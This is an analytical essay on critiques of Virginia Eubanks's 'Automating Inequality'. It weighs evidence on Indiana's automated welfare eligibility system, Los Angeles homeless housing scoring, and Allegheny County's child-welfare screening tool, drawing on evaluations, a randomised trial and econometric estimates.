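# Criticisms of Virginia Eubanks's "Automating Inequality" and Her Responses

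## The book's argument and its three cases

Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) is about the automated systems American governments use to decide which poor people get help and which families to investigate. Eubanks, a political scientist at the University at Albany, had worked in economic justice and community technology movements for two decades. The book won praise in the New York Review of Books and the Harvard Law Review. Eubanks reports on three systems. One processed welfare applications in Indiana, one ranks homeless people in Los Angeles for housing, and one scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

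### The digital poorhouse

In *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks argues that these systems continue an old American way of managing poor people, and she calls them the digital poorhouse. She writes that the digital poorhouse deters poor people from claiming public resources, polices their work, spending and parenting, tries to predict their behaviour, and punishes those who do not comply. She considers it "more evolution than revolution", the latest stage of an approach that goes back to the 1820s, although enthusiasts for big data in government like to call it disruptive.

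The original poorhouses were homes of last resort for abandoned children, old people and disabled people. The first opened in Boston in 1662 and they became common in the 1800s, as Stephanie Wykstra recounts in *Let Them Eat Efficiency*, her review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. Eubanks's Scientific American article, *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse*, describes the "scientific charity" movement that came later in the nineteenth century. Its proponents, among them Josephine Shaw Lowell of the Charity Organization Society of New York City, believed that giving relief without first investigating the applicant's morals encouraged idleness and so created poverty. Investigators therefore checked each applicant's account with neighbours, shopkeepers, doctors and clergy to separate the deserving poor from the undeserving. The movement's proponents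 considered themselves objective, yet they refused aid to newly freed African Americans. In Eubanks's view, they recognised bias only in the deliberate favouritism of individuals, and so missed the bias in their own methods.

Eubanks dates the arrival of computers in welfare administration to the late 1960s and early 1970s. The welfare rights movement had just won poor families legal protection against rules officials had used to turn them away, and a backlash coincided with a recession. According to Princeton CITP's *Automating Inequality*, a blog account of the book's launch, administrators who could no longer lawfully discriminate commissioned digital systems instead. Eubanks writes that nearly half of the people below the poverty line received federal aid in 1973, and 30 percent did a decade later.

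Eubanks's claim that automation hides political choices matters most for the later dispute. She writes in Scientific American that administrators and data scientists tend to regard their systems as triage, a way of dividing too little help among too many people. She argues that the shortage is itself the result of a decision, which the systems make look natural. She told NPR, in *'Automating Inequality'*, that she feared officials were using such tools "as a kind of empathy override". In *The Digital Poorhouse*, an extract from the book, Eubanks (2018) grants that the people who made these decisions forty years ago often followed actuarial procedures that worked more like computers than like people, though the final decision was still left to human discretion.

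### Indiana: welfare by call centre

Before Indiana automated its welfare system, a family that wanted food stamps, cash assistance or Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) went to a local office, which held its papers and assigned it a caseworker. Governor Mitch Daniels thought that the personal ties between caseworkers and families invited fraud. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract with IBM and a group of partner companies to automate and privatise the process. Eubanks puts the contract's value at $1.16 billion, while the Indiana Supreme Court (2016) puts it at $1.3 billion. Daniels promised to save $500 million in administration and another $500 million by finding fraud and ineligible claimants.

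About 1,500 state employees moved to private jobs in regional call centres, where they were no longer assigned particular families. Software put tasks in a queue and each call went to the next free worker, so people who rang again would have to explain their case again. The state encouraged applicants to use an online form, although nearly half of low-income families had no internet access. It had also failed to digitise decades of paperwork, so people who already received benefits had to send in all their documents again.

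Most of the damage came from a rule about those documents. An applicant might have to supply 20 or 30 of them, such as bank statements, identity cards and utility bills, and if one was missing the agency rejected the application for having "failed to cooperate", according to the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation whose Indiana branch fought the practice in court. The rejection letters did not identify the missing document, and the rule applied even when the applicant was not at fault. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who reviewed the book in SIAM News (2018), puts the number of faxed documents the centre lost at 283,000. A missed appointment could have the same result. Omega Young, whose case Eubanks describes, called in the fall of 2008 to say that she was in hospital with ovarian cancer and could not attend an appointment to renew her Medicaid. The state cut off her benefits for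 failure to cooperate. She died on March 1, 2009, and won her appeal the next day.

Indiana issued one million denials in three years, 54 percent more than in the three years before. Davis also reports that the combined error rate rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent between 2006 and 2008, and that most of the increase came from wrongful denials.

According to Midpage's summary of the litigation, the system had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties when Daniels cancelled the contract in late 2009. Louisville Public Media (2017) reported that he cancelled it less than three years into its ten-year term, after complaints about long waits and lost documents. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), Case Clips' digest of the Indiana Supreme Court's ruling, the court found that the denial notices did not explain enough but allowed the state to refuse food stamps to applicants who had actually failed to cooperate.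 The state and IBM had meanwhile sued each other, and that suit ended with an award of $125 million to the state for IBM's breach of contract (Case Clips, 2019).

Eubanks argues that IBM and its partners delivered much of what the state had asked for, and that the modernisation was "a high-tech Trojan horse" for an old-fashioned effort to cut benefits. She points out that the contract made response time in the call centres a key measure of performance, but not the accuracy of decisions.

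### Los Angeles: a queue for too few homes

Los Angeles introduced its coordinated entry system in 2013 to replace a haphazard arrangement that sometimes favoured the homeless people who were best able to look after themselves. Homeless people now answer survey questions about mental health crises, drug use and the potential for self-harm, and give their full name, date of birth and social security number. A program called the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool turns the answers into a score from 1 for low risk to 17 for very vulnerable. People with higher scores are more likely to need emergency medical or mental health care. A second algorithm then matches people with housing they may be eligible for, giving priority to the most vulnerable.

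The system can match homeless people with housing only when housing is available. Eubanks told NPR that Los Angeles had 58,000 unhoused people, 75 percent of whom had no shelter of any kind. She quotes the public interest lawyer Gary Blasi, who called homelessness "a carpentry problem" rather than a systems engineering problem. Most people who answer the survey therefore don't get a home through it, but their answers stay on file for years. Eubanks worries that the police will use them. Sleeping in a park or leaving belongings on the sidewalk is an offence, homeless people can rarely pay the fine, and an unpaid fine leads to a warrant.

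### Allegheny County: scoring a call

The third system, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), is a statistical model that informs a human decision. It scores referrals, which are reports to the child welfare hotline that a child may be abused or neglected. Allegheny County has used it since August 2016, and its Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page still describes it as part of the hotline's work.

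Pennsylvania law limits which reports the AFST can affect. If a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, the county must begin an investigation within 24 hours, and hotline staff have no say. Such calls made up 17 percent of reports in 2015, according to the designers' account of their method, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). The county may investigate or dismiss the remaining reports, which concern less severe neglect and problems such as a parent's drug use or homelessness, and these are the ones the AFST can affect. There were 11,751 of them in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018).

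Suppose a teacher calls the hotline about a nine-year-old boy who keeps coming to school hungry. A call screener records the allegation, identifies the other people in the household and looks up their past dealings with county services. The screener rates the risk to the boy and the threat to his safety, and only then runs the AFST. The program collects records on everyone named in the referral, calculates scores from 1 to 20 for each child in the household, and displays the highest. Each score covers five percent of the children in past referrals, so a 20 puts a child in the top five percent for predicted risk. The screener takes all of this to a supervisor, who may send someone for a brief visit to the home before deciding whether to open an investigation, a step the county calls screening in. Investigators and courts never see the score.

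In the version Eubanks studied, the highest scores produced an alert reading "mandatory screen-in". The designers set the threshold to catch as many cases of fatal or near-fatal abuse as possible. In a test on past referrals, 24 percent of all referrals scored above the threshold, as did 49 percent of those linked to such abuse. The word "mandatory" was misleading, since a supervisor could override the alert and document the reason. In the first full year, supervisors screened in 63 percent of the referrals with the alert and 30 percent of those with low scores. Eubanks had written that a high enough score "automatically triggers an investigation", which the county called false. Eubanks (2018) answered that a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it.

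The scores draw on the county's data warehouse, which held records from 29 service areas on about one million people, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017). The designers used part of this data: child welfare records, jail bookings, juvenile probation, mental health and addiction treatment, and public benefits such as food stamps, along with the poverty rate of the family's ZIP code. They tested more than 800 variables on 76,964 records from 2010 to 2014 and kept 112. They left out race, which hardly improved accuracy, but warned that other variables, such as criminal history, are correlated with it. Youth Today's *Pittsburgh misuses big data to target poor children for foster care* (2018) reports that, by Eubanks's count, a quarter of the variables measure poverty directly and another quarter measure contact with the child welfare and juvenile justice systems.

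Deaths and near-deaths from abuse were too rare to model, and the records on neglect contained no meaningful finding of proven maltreatment, so the designers chose two proxy outcomes, recorded events that stand in for the harm. The model predicted whether a child would be referred again within two years if staff dismissed the referral, and whether the child would be placed in foster care within two years if they investigated it. The screener saw whichever score was higher. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services defended both proxies as reasonably independent of the agency, because referrals come from the community and a judge decides on placement after hearing lawyers for every side.

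The tool has since changed, so studies of it do not all concern the same version. In late 2018 the county dropped the first proxy, so the AFST now predicts only placement. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that high scores for repeat referral could reflect custody disputes in which people call repeatedly, and that referral is the most racially disproportionate step in the process. They also removed the public benefit records, because the data had changed over time, and added birth records and the content of the allegation. A "high-risk protocol" replaced the mandatory screen-in. It makes investigation the default for scores above 17 if any child is 16 or younger, and a supervisor who disagrees must justify the override in writing. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes a slightly lower age limit and a matching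 "low-risk protocol", which makes dismissal the default for scores from 1 to 12 if every child is at least seven.

### Her two charges against the AFST

Eubanks's first charge is that the county's data overrepresents poor families. The data warehouse records help with child care or addiction when a family gets it from the county, but not when the family pays for a nanny or uses private insurance for treatment. She writes in Scientific American that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting" and may miss abuse in middle-class homes. Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data office, had told her in an interview, "We definitely oversample the poor." The county replied that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families. Eubanks took this to mean that it raised the score for the other 55 percent.

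The second charge is that the AFST predicts what the agency and the courts will do rather than whether anyone has harmed a child. Foster placement is an official decision. Repeat referral, a proxy the county later dropped, depends on who calls the hotline, and Eubanks told NPR that callers report Black and biracial families three and a half times as often as white ones. The racial gap was much smaller in how staff screened the children who had been referred. In a 2010 study she cites, they screened in 69 percent of cases involving Black and biracial children and 65 percent of those involving white children. She adds that a prediction of this kind can help cause the outcome it predicts. A high score leads to an investigation, the neighbours notice the caseworker and call the hotline about the next thing they see, and if the parent eventually loses the child, the prediction is counted as correct.

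Critics object that Eubanks does not compare automated systems with the fallible caseworkers who made the decisions before, that three cases cannot support such a general claim, and that she offers few numbers.

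## Whether the algorithms are worse than the caseworkers

The first of these objections appeared in the Harvard Business Review in July 2018. *Want Less-Biased Decisions?* (Miller, 2018) listed *Automating Inequality* among recent books and articles that portray algorithms as opaque, biased and unaccountable. Alex Miller, then a doctoral candidate at the Wharton School, found much of this work illuminating but complained that the critics "rarely ask how well the systems they analyze would operate without algorithms". He did not work through Eubanks's cases, so his criticism applies to this body of work as a whole.

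Miller accepts that an algorithm trained on past decisions picks up some of the prejudice of the people who made them. But he argues that the algorithm should be compared with those people, and that they were usually worse. Psychologists since Paul Meehl in the 1950s have found that very simple formulas predict important clinical outcomes better than experts do. Miller adds more recent examples from lending, hiring, company boards and the courts. In one, researchers calculated that an algorithm making New York bail decisions could cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no rise in crime, and also reduce racial disparities. If that is typical, showing that an algorithm is biased is not by itself a reason to go back to human judgement. Miller also accepts that where an algorithm proves more biased than the existing process, the existing process should stay.

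Eubanks does make the comparison for Indiana, where she counts denials before and after automation. The objection is stronger for Allegheny County, though Miller's evidence there was thin. It was a line in the New York Times Magazine that the AFST was "less bad at weighing biases than human screeners have been", printed more than a year before anyone had published an evaluation of the tool's effects. The county cites better evidence on its page about the AFST, an analysis of screening decisions made before it adopted the tool built by Vaithianathan and colleagues. Staff had dismissed 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones.

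These figures measure how often staff disagreed with a score they had never seen, because a "highest-risk" case is one in which the model predicts that a child will enter foster care. If the figures were read as error rates, a screener who dismissed a trivial allegation against a family with a long record would count as having made a mistake. The figures also depend on the cutoffs between risk classes. A table in the designers' report, published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, shows that staff dismissed 25 percent of cases in the top class and screened in only 24 percent of those in the bottom one.

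The scores carry some information about harm. When the designers linked referrals to records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, they found that 3.14 percent of children with a placement score of 20 had come to the hospital after a physical assault, compared with 0.18 percent of those with a score of 1. So it is reasonable to worry about high-scoring children whom staff dismissed. But supervisors often overrode the tool's "mandatory" alert, so such dismissals continued after it was introduced.

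Rachel Thomas, a data scientist who co-founded fast.ai, replied that Miller names three complaints about algorithms but discusses only bias, leaving out opacity and accountability. She does not dispute that people are biased, but argues that an organisation can apply one algorithm to far more people than any single official decides about, so the same bias recurs everywhere. She takes an example from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, in which a student with bipolar disorder applied to bag groceries and failed the same personality test at every shop. Human managers might have shared the prejudice, but one of them might have hired him. Thomas also argues that people who believe a system is objective see no need for appeals. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the home care of a woman with cerebral palsy by 20 hours a week, and it took a court case to reveal mistakes in the software. Thomas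 rejects the choice between human and machine, and asks instead how the two could make better decisions together.

Miller's comparison is still needed after Thomas's reply, but it should cover whether families can challenge a decision as well as accuracy. A county could improve on both. Thomas's worry that staff may not dare to override a score fits Allegheny County poorly, because supervisors there often did so. The AFST advises the staff who make the decision, so it already combines an algorithm with human decision-makers, as she recommends. Whether this particular combination works remains an open question.

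### Eubanks's answer: most of the gap opens before screening

Eubanks takes up the same question in her Scientific American article, published four months after Miller's, but does not mention him. She concedes that racial discrimination in social services has deep roots and calls the wish to eliminate bias "laudable". She writes that the historical problem in child welfare has been too much attention to Black families. In Allegheny County in 2016, Black children made up 38 percent of the children in foster care but less than 19 percent of young people.

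Eubanks answers that the AFST intervenes at the wrong point. Most of the racial gap arises when callers report Black and biracial families far more often than white ones. Staff then screen in the two groups at similar rates, 69 and 65 percent in the 2010 study she cites.

Suppose, using made-up referral rates, that callers report 60 of every 1,000 Black children and 20 of every 1,000 white children. If staff screen in 69 percent of the reported Black children and 65 percent of the reported white children, they investigate about 41 and 13. With a perfect tool that made staff screen in both groups at 65 percent, they would investigate 39 and 13, and the gap in investigations would shrink from 28 per 1,000 children to 26. If referral rates were equal instead and screening didn't change, the gap would almost close.

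Later data suggest that screening contributes more to the racial gap in investigations than Eubanks's figures imply, though still less than referrals do. In the year and a half before the AFST, staff screened in 53 percent of referred Black children and 44 percent of referred white children, a gap more than twice the one Eubanks cites. At the same made-up referral rates, staff would investigate 32 of every 1,000 Black children and 9 of every 1,000 white children. Screening in 44 percent of both groups would lower the first figure to 26. Unequal screening would therefore account for about a quarter of the gap in investigations per 1,000 children, compared with less than a tenth under Eubanks's figures.

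Eubanks goes further and warns that limiting screeners' discretion "may amplify racial injustice", because their judgement can override the prejudice of the people who call. Her own figures are in tension with this. To offset prejudiced calls, screeners would have to dismiss a larger share of the referrals about Black children, but in the 2010 study they dismissed a slightly smaller share.

She also comes close to saying that automation moves discretion to the designers instead of removing it. She writes that economists and data scientists are as likely as call screeners to hold mistaken beliefs about poor white families and families of colour, and that the mathematics hides those beliefs once designers program them into a tool. She offers no evidence in the article that designers and call screeners are equally prejudiced. But designers clearly make consequential choices, such as which proxy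 outcomes to use and where to set the threshold for the alert.

### Before and after the AFST

The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to find out what the tool had changed. The county and several foundations, including the Richard King Mellon Foundation and Casey Family Programs, paid for the tool and its evaluation. The first report, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published in April 2019, compares about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. It excludes referrals that the county must investigate by law. The evaluators counted an investigation as accurate if the agency took further action or if someone referred the child again within 60 days.

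| Unadjusted rate | Before the AFST | After the AFST |
|---|---|---|
| Referred Black children screened in | 53.1% | 50.3% |
| Referred white children screened in | 43.7% | 42.9% |
| Accurate investigations, Black children | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| Accurate investigations, white children | 39.3% | 46.4% |

The gap in screening among referred children fell from 9.4 to 7.4 percentage points. Almost all of the improvement in accuracy was for white children, and part of it faded with time. Among Black children whom staff had screened out, the share with no new referral within 60 days fell from 84.4 to 83.0 percent. The evaluators concluded that the AFST had a modest positive effect on some outcomes and found no large or consistent racial differences. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) described the results as somewhat disappointing for anyone who had hoped for a larger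 gain in accuracy, but said they did not support critics who had expected racial disparities to widen.

The study cannot isolate the tool's effect because, at the same time, the county changed its rules on home visits and gave call screeners a larger role in recommending decisions. Its measure of accuracy also depends on what investigators decide and whom the community reports, the same two influences that Eubanks objects to in the model.

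A second phase, which the county summarised in September 2023, dealt with part of this problem. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* describes how the Stanford team used the reports that must be investigated as a control group. The AFST cannot affect whether staff screen those in, so a change seen in both these and discretionary referrals probably has another cause. After investigating a discretionary referral, the agency became 20 percent less likely to open a case for services, but the rate also fell by 18.4 percent in the control group. Removals from home after an investigation also declined, but the change in the control group was smaller and not statistically significant.

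According to the county's summary, the racial gap among referred children shrank by 32 percent for investigations and 92 percent for case openings, and the gap in removals within six months disappeared. Only the reduction in case openings was statistically significant. That gap shrank by 15 percent in the control group, so the tool may well have contributed to the rest of the reduction. The results for investigations and removals could be due to chance. The period after the change ran from October 2019 to March 2021, so most of it fell in the pandemic. The evaluators adjusted for the children's characteristics and for time, but the control group accounts for the pandemic's effect only if it was the same for both kinds of referral.

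Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, examined 79,725 discretionary referrals from 2010 to September 2019, before the pandemic, to see whether the gap between Black and white children changed when the AFST was introduced. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child. The tool cut that gap by 3.3 points. Among referred children, the gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. A comparison with reports that must be investigated gave a similar result for removals. False positives and false negatives declined for both groups, but the researchers judged errors by whether a removal followed, so a wrongful removal would count as a correct prediction.

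This is the strongest evidence from Allegheny County that the AFST improved on the baseline. In a draft of the paper, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) disclosed that the county had contracted Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan to develop the tool, and that nobody had commissioned the study. The draft suggests that the gap narrowed partly because staff screened in more of the high-scoring referrals about white children. People who regard investigations as a form of policing will see this as spreading a harm more equally, while the agency can count it as white children getting help they used to miss.

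### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran the only randomised trial among these studies, in a large Colorado county with a similar tool. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their scores either shown to staff or hidden. Teams of about five workers discussed each referral. They could consult the score or ignore it, and no score triggered a mandatory alert. The Princeton Center for Health and Wellbeing funded the work, which is part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein.

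The trial bears on Eubanks's second charge, that these models predict what agencies do and not what happens to children, because Grimon and Mills measured harm in hospital records. In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose scores staff could see had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries. A combined index of six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The fall in the index was barely significant (p = 0.046), and Grimon and Mills had preregistered the six components but not the index. Teams investigated the same share of families overall but chose different ones, and not simply those with high scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

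The trial provides much less evidence about race. Differences in harm between groups roughly halved, but the change was not statistically significant, and only 3.6 percent of the children, fewer than 200, were Black. Workers with the tool did investigate low-scoring Black children less often, at rates close to those for other low-scoring children. The county is also richer than the national average and 92 percent white. Eiermann warns in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that research on such tools mostly covers single jurisdictions, so it is largely uncertain how far the results apply elsewhere.

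### The tool without the staff

All of these comparisons are between staff who had a score and staff who did not. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University examined what would happen if the AFST made the decisions alone, because critics including Eubanks feared that a government short of money might one day allow this. If the tool had screened in a comparable share of calls, it would have selected two-thirds of the referred Black children and about half of all other referred children, according to an Associated Press story on the Pulitzer Center's website. That gap is roughly 17 percentage points, compared with about 7 between Black and white children when staff used the tool in the first Stanford evaluation. The two figures cover different periods and comparison groups, but staff evidently narrowed the gap that the scores alone would have produced.

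GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) gives an example of what caseworkers weigh. A relative reported a filthy house, parents using cocaine and a one-year-old left alone. Someone from the agency visited and found the house clean, the mother a year sober and at home full-time, and the father working, though he said he was using again. A record of past drug problems is little help in judging which of these facts should decide the case.

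The Associated Press coverage led to a dispute in May 2022. The county objected to several points about the tool's effect on racial disparities, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers published a reply to what the county's page on the AFST calls inaccuracies in a report about their work. Yet Logan Stapleton, who co-wrote the study, had told the Associated Press, "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families." Much of the disagreement is about the baseline. The two-thirds figure describes a policy the county has never had, which is why Rittenhouse and colleagues call the exercise purely theoretical. The figure cannot show whether the AFST made things better or worse than before 2016.

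This evidence does support Eubanks's warning about discretion, and it counts against Miller, who wrote about algorithms replacing people. In Colorado, too, Grimon and Mills estimated that the algorithm alone would probably have done worse than workers using it, and would have placed more Hispanic and low-income children under investigation. The argument that the AFST improves on the old baseline therefore depends on keeping the staff.

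### Referred children and all children

The narrower gap after 2016 does not refute Eubanks's point about referral, because all of these studies begin after someone has called the hotline. With the made-up rates of 60 and 20 referrals per 1,000, staff would have investigated 32 of every 1,000 Black children and 9 of every 1,000 white children before the AFST. At the screening rates that followed its introduction, they would investigate 30 and 9. Black children would still be about three and a half times as likely to be investigated, even though the gap among referred children had shrunk by a fifth. The studies also do not measure how often callers report each group, so they could not detect whether investigations make neighbours readier to call, as Eubanks suspects.

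The evidence does count against Eubanks's claim that screeners' discretion makes little difference once a child has been referred. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before the AFST, staff were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black child than a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment. They also cite research from Michigan in which call screeners accounted for up to 19 percent of the unwarranted racial gap in foster care placement. Other people account for most of the gap, as she would expect, but the screeners' share is too large to dismiss. Her warning that less discretion might worsen racial injustice has not come true under the AFST as the county has used it, with supervisors free to overrule the score.

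Race is only part of her complaint. Her first criticism was that the county's data single out poor families, but the Allegheny evaluations report their results by race, age and risk score, not by family income. The Colorado trial did examine income, and found that the difference in harm between low-income children and others fell by about half when workers could see the score, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

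## Whether three cases and few numbers can support the claim

In his SIAM News review, Ernest Davis praises *Automating Inequality* as deeply researched, but he does not think its three case studies are decisive evidence that computerisation has hurt poor people "in material respects", by which he means depriving them of services, housing or goods.

Davis's reasons differ from case to case. In Indiana, only an estimated 1.5 percent of decisions were wrongful denials before automation. Davis calls the automation an enormous fiasco but considers the failure "almost entirely organizational", because the computers contributed only a web form and an ordinary database. The software does much more in Los Angeles and Allegheny County, where he finds it unclear whether the computerised systems perform worse than any alternative. He thinks the coordinated entry system in Los Angeles is better than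 what came before, and notes that Eubanks concedes this.

Davis then asks whether the benefits of these tools outweigh the other harms they may do to poor people, such as a greater risk of arrest, the possible loss of their children, and the loss of privacy. He thinks Eubanks's studies leave "no reason for confidence and many grounds for skepticism". He puts the burden of proof on her to show material harm, but on the people who run the systems to show that the benefits outweigh these other harms.

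The complaint that the book has few numbers is a little unfair. Louise Russell-Prywata, who reviewed it for the London School of Economics, found that it was not light on statistics, although it is built around individual stories. But the Indiana figures lack a comparison. Eubanks's count of denied applications runs into the Great Recession, when more people applied for help, so some of the increase would probably have happened without IBM.

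### Why Eubanks chose these cases

Pacific Standard's *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor* notes that relying on just three case studies has clear limitations, but no reviewer seems to have developed the objection about generalising into a full argument against the book.

Eubanks replies by explaining how she chose the cases. In *The High-Tech Poorhouse*, Sam Adler-Bell's (2018) interview with her for Jacobin, she said that they "ramp up in difficulty". Readers condemn Indiana easily, she explained, and she did not want to leave them with a story of bad intentions and bad results. In a September 2018 discussion on the WELL, an online forum (Davidow, Eubanks and McCorduck, *Virginia Eubanks, Automating Inequality*, 2018), she wrote that she would have chosen very different cases for a book of horror stories. She wrote of Los Angeles and Allegheny County, "These are some of the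 BEST systems we have, not the worst." She said their designers meant well, kept the tools under public control and consulted the people who would use them.

A best case is a good answer to anyone who believes that careful design is enough. A single system that is open, publicly owned and well intentioned but still treats poor families unjustly is enough to prove that those qualities do not guarantee justice. But the book also claims that high-tech tools in general profile, police and punish the poor. To support that claim, Eubanks would need to know how many systems do harm and how much harm they do, and a best case cannot show either.

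Eubanks ranks systems by how agencies built and governed them, so the ones she ranks best may not have the best results. A secretive tool in another county might score badly on all her criteria and do less damage, perhaps because staff ignore it. Harm from the best systems would show that the others do more only if the best systems also had the best results and the harm came from something all the systems share.

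Her argument also requires Allegheny County to have done everything right, but she changed her account of the county's transparency. In January 2018 she told Adler-Bell that the county was "completely transparent". In February she complained that it was only partly transparent, because it would not release its model's weights, and by September she was calling Los Angeles and Allegheny County "(mostly) transparent". A believer in good design could reply that Allegheny County fell short of the ideal and so does not refute it.

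Eubanks's interviews cannot show what share of applicants a system injured, because she looked for people who had been hurt. Earlier in the WELL discussion, which Lebkowsky and Davidow (2018) opened, she explained that she had chosen to write journalism rather than scholarship. She did more than a hundred interviews, with designers and officials as well as poor families, but began each story with the people the system had affected most, such as applicants who lost their benefits in Indiana. Interviews like these are a good way to discover how a system injures people.

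### The exchange with Allegheny County

Wired published an extract from the book on January 15, 2018, and the county responded on January 31. The county's page on the AFST summarises the response, in which the county complained of "numerous inaccuracies" by an author whom the department had invited in. Eubanks (2018) answered on her website on February 16, recounting the county's objections. The county gave its own version of several of them in the FAQ it updated that August.

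The county objected to Eubanks's description of the AFST as targeting poor families. She stood by her charge that the county's data overrepresent them, but added that she was not asking the county to end poverty before improving its child welfare services.

The tool scores only families whom someone has reported, so "targeting" is misleading if it suggests that the tool searches the county's records for poor families. But figures in the FAQ give Eubanks some support. About a tenth of referrals received no score because the county held only details such as age and address for the people involved. In the tool's first year, staff screened in 25 percent of the referrals without a score, compared with 30 percent of those with low scores and 49 percent of those with high scores below the mandatory threshold. Staff were therefore least likely to investigate the families with the fewest county records.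 These referrals may have been less serious, though, and the county gives no comparable figure from before the AFST.

Eubanks read too much into the county's figure on whether using public services raises a family's score. Receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, but it may have made no difference for some of the other 55 percent. According to the FAQ, the effect depends on who in the referral received the service, what kind it was, and how recently and for how long they received it. The dispute concerns only the first version of the AFST, because the designers later removed the public benefit records.

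The weights would have helped to settle this. The first AFST used logistic regression, a method that multiplies each variable by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The county had published its list of variables, but according to Eubanks it and the designers refused her request for the weights. The FAQ published six months after her request did not give them either. An outsider could therefore see that the model used food stamp records, but not whether they raised or lowered a family's predicted risk. With the weights, anyone could have calculated an imaginary family's score with and without food stamps. To check the 45 percent figure, they would also have needed data on real families.

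Eubanks has the stronger case on whether a high score "automatically" triggers an investigation, at least about the rule. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the rule almost as she does, calling a referral with the alert an "auto screen-in" and explaining that investigation is the default but not required. On its page, the county went further than Eubanks and told readers that the allegations in these calls "must be investigated". In practice, staff agreed with the alert in only 61 percent of cases between December 2016 and November 2018, whereas someone who read only her original sentence would have expected a figure close to 100 percent.

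Her last point is the weakest. The county had acknowledged that staff dismissed about 30 percent of the cases with the highest scores. Eubanks described these as "thrown out as baseless" and inferred an unacceptably high error rate. But supervisors dismiss referrals before anyone has investigated them, so a dismissal does not show that a referral was baseless. Either the supervisor or the score could be wrong. The county's figures on screening before the AFST have the same limitation.

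The children's later outcomes are better evidence. In the records the designers studied, half of the highest-risk children whom staff investigated entered foster care within two years, according to the FAQ. Among the lowest-risk referrals that staff investigated, one percent led to a placement. The score clearly separates the two groups, but half of the highest-risk children did not enter foster care in that time, so by the model's own measure a high score was wrong about half the time.

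Eubanks also had reason to ask for clearer information about accuracy when she responded to a statement in the New York Times Magazine that the AFST was 90 percent accurate. The FAQ gives a figure of 70 percent for predicting placement when the tool was introduced, and acknowledges that earlier editions overstated it because of a problem with how the designers split their data. The 70 percent is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who later enters foster care above one who does not, rather than the share of decisions that are correct, so guessing would score 50 percent. Hornby Zeller Associates, which the county hired to evaluate how it introduced the tool, surveyed call screeners and found that only half were confident in its ability to assess risk. Nearly three-quarters occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent frequently did.

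### What automation cost people in Indiana

Eubanks's Indiana figures lacked a comparison, which the economists Wu and Meyer provided five years after her book in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023). They could do so because IBM's system never reached the whole state. It started in 12 counties in October 2007, and expanded to 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May. The remaining 33 kept their local caseworkers. Wu and Meyer thank Eubanks for comments and draw on her book for some of the history, but their estimates come from administrative records on nearly three million people.

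Their method is called difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the equation is:

log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + β × automated + population controls + error

"Automated" is 1 for a county once it has IBM's system and 0 otherwise. The county effect absorbs lasting differences, such as the greater poverty of the automated counties. The month effect absorbs anything that affected every county at once, including the recession. β is the remaining change in enrolment that is specific to the automated counties. It measures the effect of automation only if enrolment in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Food stamp enrolment had done so for 18 years. Wu and Meyer left out the two most populous counties, Marion and Lake, because they were too unlike the automated ones.

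| Enrolment compared with the counties that were not automated | One year after the rollout | Average over three years | Six years after the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | 15% lower | 10.1% lower | 3% lower (not statistically significant) |
| Cash assistance | 24% lower | 19.0% lower | No difference |
| Medicaid | 4% lower | 2.8% lower | 2% lower |

The results for food stamps hold up when Wu and Meyer add counties across the state border to the comparison. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, barely changed. The Medicaid estimate, however, loses statistical significance when they allow for the possibility that chance events affected counties in the same part of the rollout in similar ways.

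The losses fit Eubanks's view that the paperwork was to blame. People on cash assistance had to renew every six months and report every change in income, people on food stamps renewed every six to twelve months, and people on Medicaid usually renewed once a year. Enrolment fell most where people had to prove their eligibility most often. Since cash assistance also goes to needier families, Wu and Meyer checked whether this explained the pattern by looking at people who received all three benefits when the rollout began. The pattern held among them. Over three years, automation reduced their enrolment in cash assistance by 11.5 percent and in food stamps by 4.2 percent, and had almost no effect on their enrolment in Medicaid.

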